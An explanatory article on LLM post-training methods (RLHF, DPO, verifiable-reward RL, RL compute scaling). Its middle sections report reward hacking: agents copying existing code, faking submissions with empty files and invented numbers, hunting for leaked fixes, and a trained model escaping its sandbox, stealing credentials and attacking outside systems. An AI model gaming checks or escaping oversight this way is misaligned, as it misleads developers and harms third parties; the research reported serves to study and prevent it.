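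His main example partly supports the critics. He asked versions of the open model Tülu 3 from before and after preference training to explain RLHF. The later version's answer is longer, with numbered points and bold headings, but he says the two answers contain similar information. He also concedes that many developers overdid it. In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported small models that beat GPT-4 on automatic chat benchmarks, although few people found those models useful. Some benchmarks had to correct for length. In its first Qwen report, Alibaba noted that preference training improved human ratings but lowered other scores.

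Summarization provides better evidence that preferences can teach more than style. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, which changed the meaning but almost none of the wording. Their larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97 percent of the time. A metric that counts shared words would give both versions nearly the same score. Labelers also rated the trained models' summaries as more accurate, more complete and easier to read. But reward models learn style along with substance, and RLHF strengthens both. The same reward model was biased toward length. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

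### Direct preference optimization

RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory and compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists four models that must be in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and PPO's critic. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids most of this memory use and generation.

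Their derivation starts from the exact form of the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Any policy can therefore serve as a reward model. It implicitly gives a high reward to the answers it has made more likely than the reference model did. The term Z(x) would be far too expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one, the predicted preference depends on

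h = β log [π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)]

DPO minimizes −log [1 / (1 + exp(−h))]. This is the reward model's loss, with the language model's probabilities in place of a separate score. Training starts at h = 0, where the predicted preference is 50 percent. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 0.14 and the predicted preference to 53 percent. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

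DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data and optimization are ideal. It still doesn't meet the definition of reinforcement learning, which concerns how a method pursues its objective, because it normally trains on stored pairs. Rafailov and colleagues themselves call it "RL-free". Others use the term "reinforcement learning" more loosely. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, introduces DPO as "a reinforcement learning approach".

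DPO spread quickly in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who could run SFT could run DPO on public preference data, without tuning PPO. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Lambert and Timbers (2026) write in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that by 2024 the standard open recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Companies with closed models kept using many rounds of RLHF.

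Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that it rose and then fell in the same way with DPO and similar methods. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

### Stored pairs or fresh samples

Two studies in April and May 2024 examined whether DPO has drawbacks because it does not sample responses during training. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that DPO led many academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and reinforcement learning.

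An example with three possible answers illustrates a weakness of DPO. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimize it by writing the first answer 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent of the time. That policy makes the preferred answer less likely than before and mostly writes an answer nobody has evaluated. PPO rules it out because its KL penalty would be infinite. The example is extreme, since real language models give every answer some probability. But in a small simulation with nonzero probabilities, DPO still raised the probability of one answer that was missing from the data from 11 to 23 percent.

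The team then compared the methods on real tasks. In the table, "iterative DPO" means the model writes new answers between rounds of DPO. The "safe answers" and "helpfulness" results are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on safety preferences, and helpfulness is measured relative to an existing model. The last column shows how many competitive programming problems a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and submitted ten.

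| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

The difference was much smaller in ordinary dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42 percent of cases and DPO's better in 30 percent, with the rest tied.

DPO's zero in the programming result is weak evidence about learning from human preferences. PPO got its reward from running test cases, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, which the model hadn't written. The DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code, so its score reflects a training run that broke down. PPO was also fragile until the team tuned it. With small batches and no other adjustments, it reduced the success rate on introductory problems in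 another programming benchmark from 38.6 percent to 18.0 percent. After three changes, of which normalizing the advantages helped most on these problems, the rate reached 44.4 percent.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner comparison, run at Google DeepMind. Both kinds of training used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's. The offline version learned from stored pairs, while the online version learned from pairs that the current model had just written, with a preference model choosing the winner. That preference model had learned from the same stored pairs, so the online version had no additional human judgments. By the two tests, only the online version counts as reinforcement learning.

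On all four datasets, online training reached a higher peak, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations:

- Online training might do better because it covers a wider range of answers, or because the stored answers were poor. Experiments that varied the data didn't support either explanation.
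- Offline training might produce models that are worse at telling good answers from bad. In fact, these models were better at it than the online ones and still wrote worse answers.
- The gap might come from the type of loss, or disappear in larger models. It persisted with another loss and at every size they tried.

Offline training did improve when the stored answers were similar to what the starting model would write, which makes the data more like the first stage of online training. This supports the view that fresh samples matter, although a model again judged the answers in place of people, and the study didn't compare the methods using equal amounts of computing. The result doesn't explain how a preference model with no new human data can add anything. A year later, Swamy and colleagues suggested that it can because judging answers is easier to learn than writing them.

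Theoretical work hasn't shown that either DPO or RLHF is better in general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) concludes that the choice between them depends on how flexible the models are, how much data there is, and how badly the assumptions about preferences fail.

### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is no longer the main part of post-training. Lambert and Timbers describe large-scale reinforcement learning as central to recipes from 2025 on, and say that in 2026 developers moved toward training many specialist models and merging them. Interconnects' recipe summaries list no separate DPO stage for three models from 2026. Two are Chinese models that start with SFT. GLM-5 then goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general use, while Kimi K2.5 has one combined reinforcement learning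 stage. For the third, MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI trains specialist models and merges them.

Some of these recipes, including Microsoft AI's, still use human preferences as one of several sources of reward. Olmo 3 kept a DPO stage in late 2025, but Lambert notes that its developers chose a final version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat benchmarks.

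DPO is now also used to prepare models for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), a recipe from August, skips the usual separate SFT stage and runs DPO twice before reinforcement learning. The first round covers a broad mixture of preferences, and the second uses synthetic preferences about long research tasks, with contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. The stated reason is that DPO can bring the model to a better starting point much more cheaply than reinforcement learning could.

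## Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A reward model limits how long developers can train, because the policy eventually finds answers that score well without being good. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model in RLHF with a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs code against a test suite.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares RLHF and RLVR. Both methods train the model to maximize the average reward of its sampled answers. In RLHF the reward is a reward model's score, while in RLVR it is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails.

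In RLVR, the model usually writes a reasoning trace before its answer. The verifier checks only the answer, but the trace is assigned the same advantage. So if writing out the reasoning leads to correct answers more often than guessing quickly does, training makes the model reason more.

### o1 and Tülu 3

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1 as a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. Its main evidence was two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Accuracy rose as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, and also as o1 used more compute to reason about each problem. Both graphs show compute on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last.

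On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 percent. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th.

OpenAI didn't disclose where o1's rewards came from, so calling o1 an example of RLVR is an inference. The pattern of its improvements supports this. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks, where answers are harder to check.

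Two months later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3* and published the data and code. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and applied SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The RLVR prompts covered school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. The table shows the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

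| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval+, programming | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

*Tülu 3* still used RLVR only as a final step after DPO. The largest gain was 7.4 points on MATH, but almost half of it recovered what the model had lost during DPO. On other benchmarks, RLVR changed scores by less than two points. Lambert and colleagues called the method novel, although Xu and colleagues had used test results as PPO's reward earlier that year.

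### R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested whether this kind of training could do much more. *DeepSeek-R1* came out in January 2025 and later appeared in *Nature*. The figures below come from its revised text. The paper describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT entirely. The team suspected that human solutions would restrict what the model tried, since people often leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work. A fixed prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

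- *Accuracy.* In mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known one. In programming, the code had to pass test cases.
- *Format.* The reasoning had to be inside its tags.

The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models would have taken more compute.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with majority voting, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for length or checking. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. When DeepSeek doubled the length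 limit to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already seen a large amount of mathematics and code, including many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That training gave reinforcement learning plausible attempts to select from. A model that solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts.

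### The full recipe for R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language.
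3. Rejection sampling, followed by SFT on both reasoning and other material.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, with rules for reasoning tasks and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
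| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval, instruction following | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After the first stage, R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards then recovered 15 of those points and barely changed instruction following. Chat improved most in the final stage, when DeepSeek added the reward models. R1-Zero still scored higher than the finished R1 on graduate-level science.

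RLVR is therefore only one of several methods that produced R1. The preferences behind its helpfulness reward came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each of 66,000 pairs of answers four times, with the answers in random order to reduce bias toward whichever came first. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read.

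### Reasoning with a reward model

Since o1 and R1, many people have associated RLVR with long reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models to reason without verifiable rewards. The models reasoned before answering everyday requests, and an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences scored their answers. Bhaskar and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. For comparison, they trained a counterpart to each model with the same reward model and algorithm but no reasoning.

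The experiments used about 7,500 real user prompts and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In six comparisons using GRPO, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 8 points. But on a general-knowledge test, one Qwen model scored 67.3 with reasoning and 72.8 without. Models also judge the answers on these chat benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from the judges and the reward model favoring the same kinds of answers.

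This method is RLHF with a reasoning trace. RLVR often uses a trace too, but its defining feature is the verifier. Lambert and colleagues' original definition requires only that a check confirm the answer. Reasoning learned from verifiable tasks doesn't automatically carry over to other work. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their own models did much better at chat and creative writing than open models trained to reason about mathematics.

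### Graders with a rubric

A harder case is a model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. If the task is to explain how to take a painkiller, the rubric might require the answer to state the maximum daily dose, warn against alcohol and use plain language. The grading model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the proportion met.

The dose is nearly verifiable, because a program could search for the number and any careful grader would reach the same verdict. Whether the language is plain depends on the grader's judgment, much as a reward model's score depends on what it learned from its training data. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect and keeps the grader from rewarding qualities nobody listed. But *DeepSeek-R1* warns that model-assigned rewards become easier to exploit as training continues, and writing down the criteria doesn't remove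 that risk. A rubric item therefore belongs to RLVR only if careful graders would agree on the verdict, and is otherwise closer to a reward model.

### How much error a verifier can have

Even a program can give the wrong verdict. A test suite may miss a bug, or reject a correct program because its output contains an extra space. Rad and colleagues worked out how much of this error GRPO can tolerate. The answer depends on one number:

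J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

On average, a correct answer's advantage is J/σ higher than a wrong answer's, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes correct answers more likely if J is positive, has no consistent direction if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is negative.

Suppose a test suite passes 90 percent of correct programs and 30 percent of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.6. If half the model's programs are correct, the average reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation, σ, is about 0.49. Correct programs then get an average advantage of +0.61 and wrong ones −0.61, compared with +1 and −1 under a perfect test suite. The errors slow learning without reversing it, and in theory the model reaches the same final accuracy if training continues long enough. Rad and colleagues added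 artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python. Accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The result is reassuring about random errors, but less so about errors the model can learn to cause. Suppose 50 percent of a model's programs are correct, 49 percent have ordinary bugs and 1 percent use a trick that fools the tests. The tests pass 90 percent of the correct programs, 5 percent of the buggy ones and every program that uses the trick. J is then 0.83, which looks excellent, but the policy with the highest expected reward uses the trick every time. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and even a J that started high would fall as the trick spread.

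### What "verifiable" means

A program can compute a reward without making it verifiable. BLEU, for example, gives the same translation the same score every time, but a high score doesn't establish that the translation is right. Judging a reward means asking whether the check can determine that an output meets its criterion and, separately, how well that criterion matches what the developer wants.

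An answer to 17 × 24 can be checked by comparing it with 408, and a match is almost exactly what the developer wants. A test suite shows whether a program passes those tests, but passing is only evidence that the program is correct. BLEU measures how many word sequences in a translation match a reference translation, which is weak evidence that the translation is good. A reward model scores outputs without checking them against an explicit criterion.

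"Verifiable" therefore means both that a fixed procedure determines the verdict and that developers can trust the reward to some degree. Trust matters more in practice, because it determines how hard developers can train against the reward. As a rough measure, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for 10,400 updates. In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because it had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

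### A verifier that works and still gets gamed

A model can game a verifier, because the verifier doesn't check how the model reached its answer. Wording can't make the program accept 398 as equal to 408, but on a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Programming tasks offer more ways to game the verifier, because the model can often read and change files around the problem.

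*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents across many kinds of task, describes a case from a training environment called CodeWorld. The model had to supply an implementation in a target folder, and it copied one that was already in build/lib, a folder where Python's packaging tools leave copies of source code.

The tests passed because the copied code did what they required. This is still reward hacking, because the exercise was meant to teach the model to write the code. Training instead discourages honest attempts that fail because of a small mistake and reinforces searching for an existing copy, which is of little use when a customer asks for a program that doesn't exist yet.

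Verifiers can therefore be gamed in most work with tools. They are hardest to game when the answer is hard to guess and the model has no access to files or the internet.

### How often models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model exploited a shortcut ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small prediction model and measure its accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and found that it needed only a file and three numbers to pass. It submitted an empty file and made-up numbers, and passed.

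DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model, used exploits in only 0.6 percent of runs. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with cheating, but not as proof that it causes cheating. The comparison is weakened because V3's post-training also included some reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero had no training in helpfulness or safety that might have discouraged cheating. Every model used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, with rates rising to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero and 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

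Newer models still look for shortcuts when a task is hard. In November 2026, Gui tested coding models on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). Gui blocked internet access and removed the projects' later history, so there was no published fix to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action looks like ordinary engineering.

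These results don't measure how often models cheat in everyday use. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, counted attempts that couldn't succeed, and didn't test OpenAI's models. Some of the flagged actions, such as listing installed software, can be innocent. Gui believes the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The CodeWorld case makes this plausible, but Gui didn't compare models before and after such training.

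### Whether cheating spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack, or cheat on its training tasks, also misbehaved in unrelated tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompts or in synthetic documents during earlier training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in environments from Anthropic's production training. According to Thaman's summary, the misbehavior included deception about the model's goals and behavior resembling sabotage.

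Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and only partly reproduced the result. When the information came from synthetic documents, two Olmo models learned to cheat but two GPT-OSS models didn't. The Olmo models then gave misaligned responses in 6 to 13 percent of cases overall, but much of that came from a single test, Frame Colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent. In two of the four models, the documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen.

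Anthropic's next study was closer to a real training run. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack. The problem was narrower than general hostility, since the team found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. But it was harder to detect, because the trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and ordinary alignment tests mostly missed the problem.

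These actions suggest a model that pursues whatever it thinks the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. In one example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

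To measure reward-seeking, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set said that graders reward a certain coding style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other set reversed the two. If each copy tends more than the other toward the style its own documents say graders reward, the model is following the grader. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones, while their response to other authorities changed little. The late version's honesty also depended much more than an earlier version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

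### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove the shortcuts. After the CodeWorld case, *Maco-RL* deleted build files, spare copies of the source code and any project history that revealed a fix. It also stopped the model from changing the test files. In Thaman's experiments, similar measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate stayed almost the same, at 82.8 percent compared with 83.2.

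Developers can't anticipate every shortcut. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searches training environments for exploits. It found many that the team had not seen during training. The team kept patching the exploits and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find one that worked. Even so, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the same series, searched for existing fixes on several of Gui's tasks. Closing loopholes keeps cheating from earning a reward, but may not remove a tendency to cheat that the model already has.

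Another approach is to accept that some cheating will happen and try to stop it from spreading. In "inoculation prompting", the training prompt points out the loophole so that the model associates cheating with that prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this on two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models used the loophole almost every time when the prompt included the extra line, and almost never when it didn't. But a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice solving the problem, and the experiment covered only small models on a single arithmetic puzzle.

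Qi and colleagues recommend combining inoculation prompting with adversarial testing of environments and monitoring of training transcripts. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it was working to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehavior. It also wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

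## Why the shift came when it did

Verifiable rewards made long training runs possible, but they don't by themselves explain why reinforcement learning grew so quickly between 2024 and 2026.

### How large the shift was

Lambert compares the two stages in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). Beam is a 501-billion-parameter open model from the startup Reflection AI. Inkling 2 Small is a 594-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines Lab.

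| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Reflection's own account supports the reinforcement learning figure for Beam. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports a four-week run on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 7.1 million GPU-hours.

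The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) mentions "a large, unified RL run", but Lambert had to estimate how many GPUs the company used for pretraining. He assumed about 1,500 for just under three days, compared with 2,048 for nine days of reinforcement learning. Pretraining would have needed more than 6,144 GPUs to match the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning probably used more, even if the factor of four is wrong.

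Lambert also cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their compute. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5 percent of the total in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 percent. The companies still used more compute for pretraining in 2026 than in 2024 if their total compute grew more than about tenfold.

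GPU-hours measure how long chips are in use, so they overstate how much arithmetic reinforcement learning involves. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing a rollout has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. Generating text also skips the backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward.

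Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run generate text. In Microsoft AI's largest job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated text and the other 768 updated the model. Suppose the generating chips do a quarter as much arithmetic per hour as chips in pretraining, and the updating chips do just as much. The job would then average 37 percent of the pretraining rate. At that rate, Beam's ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining, which is 1.7 in GPU-hours, would be about 0.6 in arithmetic. The claim that reinforcement learning now takes more compute than pretraining is therefore safest when compute is measured in chip time.

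Chip time is still the better guide to cost, although it leaves out some costs, such as the virtual CPUs that ran Beam's practice environments. Beam used as many as 883,006 of them at once.

### Base models that sometimes succeed

The compute needed to get a successful attempt depends on the base model. Beam's run produced more than 100 million rollouts, averaging about four GPU-minutes each. At that rate, one success takes about 40 GPU-minutes on a task the model solves once in ten attempts, and about 70,000 GPU-hours on a task it solves once in a million. A better base model can therefore make reinforcement learning practical without any change to the algorithm.

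Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader version of this argument in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment and priors, meaning what the system knows before it starts. Researchers had concentrated on the algorithm for decades. OpenAI's early plan was to turn more and more of the digital world into environments and apply good algorithms to them. This produced strong players of particular games, such as Dota 2, but no system that could use a computer or browse the web in general. Yao thinks the priors were missing, and that they came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with reinforcement learning.

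Pretraining on internet text prepares a model better for conversation than for operating software. Yao proposes treating reasoning as a kind of action. A model that has learned from human text doesn't choose its thoughts at random, and a useful thought improves its next real choice. In classical reinforcement learning, adding thoughts as actions looks like a bad idea, because there is no limit to them and none earns a reward directly. They resemble empty boxes added to a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. Someone picking at random between the original two can expect to win half a million, but with an unlimited number of empty boxes, the expected winnings fall to zero. Yao argues that once the priors from pretraining and the reasoning are in place, the algorithm may be the least important part.

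The small differences that Xiong and colleagues found between simple and elaborate algorithms fit this view. Yao's evidence is historical, but an experiment in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) tests part of the argument more directly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same brief SFT and reinforcement learning run. The lower a version's loss before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it reached. This shows that the results of reinforcement learning depend on pretraining, though three versions of one model are too few to establish whether reinforcement learning fails below some minimum level of pretraining.

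Reflection reached a similar conclusion in practice. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Turing Post that frontier reinforcement learning requires "an extremely powerful base model". He gave this as a reason the company shifted from coding agents toward its own open models.

DeepSeek acknowledged finding web text written by earlier chatbots in its own data, but Microsoft AI's run is evidence that such text isn't the only reason base models improved. The company tried to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining, and began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. Some chatbot text probably got through the filters, but the finished model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 97 percent on the 2025 AIME exams without needing a stronger model's reasoning to copy.

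GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year and a half before o1, so a capable base model was not enough to start the shift.

### Tasks that a program can check

A capable model also needs problems to practice on and a reliable way to score its attempts. Microsoft AI built many of its coding tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. It kept only accepted pull requests that changed both code and tests and linked to a report of the problem. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project as it was before the change.

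The pipeline ran the project's tests on this copy with and without the real fix. Tests that fail without the fix and pass with it show whether a model has solved the problem. Tests that pass both times show whether it has broken anything else. Fewer than one in 300 pull requests became a usable task:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Accepted, with tests and a linked report | 4.87 million |
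| The project builds and runs | 2.08 million |
| The tests detect the fix | 745,452 |
| The checks work reliably in the training system | 265,617 |

Microsoft AI also collected 160,000 competitive programming problems and more than 5 million math and science questions. Another 130,000 tasks took place in simulated services, such as a travel-booking system with its own database. Lambert estimates that the leading companies train agents in about a million environments.

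Most of the raw material for checkable tasks was available long before 2024. Software projects and programming contests had been collecting pull requests and tests for years. Language models then made it cheap to extract questions from textbooks, install old software, rewrite vague problem descriptions and judge whether two answers meant the same thing. The supply of checkable tasks therefore grew partly because the models had improved.

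The first successes also needed far fewer tasks. R1-Zero's entire training run used about 333,000 questions, counting any repeats. Some checkable tasks were essential, but the abundance of such tasks explains reinforcement learning's later growth better than its start.

### Better returns than more pretraining

Another explanation is that pretraining had started to give too little improvement for its cost. Microsoft AI predicts the loss L of a pretrained model from its training compute C with a formula of this kind:

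L = a C^(−α) + E

E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and α are fitted to smaller runs. If α is 0.1, halving the part of the loss above E takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much compute.

Diminishing returns were part of this formula from the start. Researchers published laws of this form in 2020, and developers still went on to build much larger models, so the formula alone can't explain a change in 2024.

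The shift came because the alternative to more pretraining had improved. DeepSeek used about 5 percent as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and this raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME fivefold. With α at 0.1, using 5 percent more compute for pretraining would have lowered the reducible loss by about half a percent. Loss and exam scores are different measures, so this isn't an exact comparison, but the gap is so large that extra compute was clearly better used for reinforcement learning, at least for mathematics. This would have been true even if pretraining had been improving as fast as ever.

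Some researchers also thought that developers were running out of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a December 2024 talk that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. This concern may have encouraged companies to look for other ways to improve their models, but they didn't stop pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab pretrained its first Inkling model, released in 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

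Cursor's experiment suggests a reason to continue pretraining. If a lower pretraining loss leads to a higher reward during reinforcement learning, some of the benefit of pretraining now appears only after reinforcement learning. A large reinforcement learning budget then makes a good base model more valuable.

### Returns that developers could predict

Companies commit thousands of GPUs to pretraining partly because small runs predict the results of large ones. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted the success rate with an S-shaped curve:

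success rate = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, r₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Every 100 training steps, the team measured success on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run.

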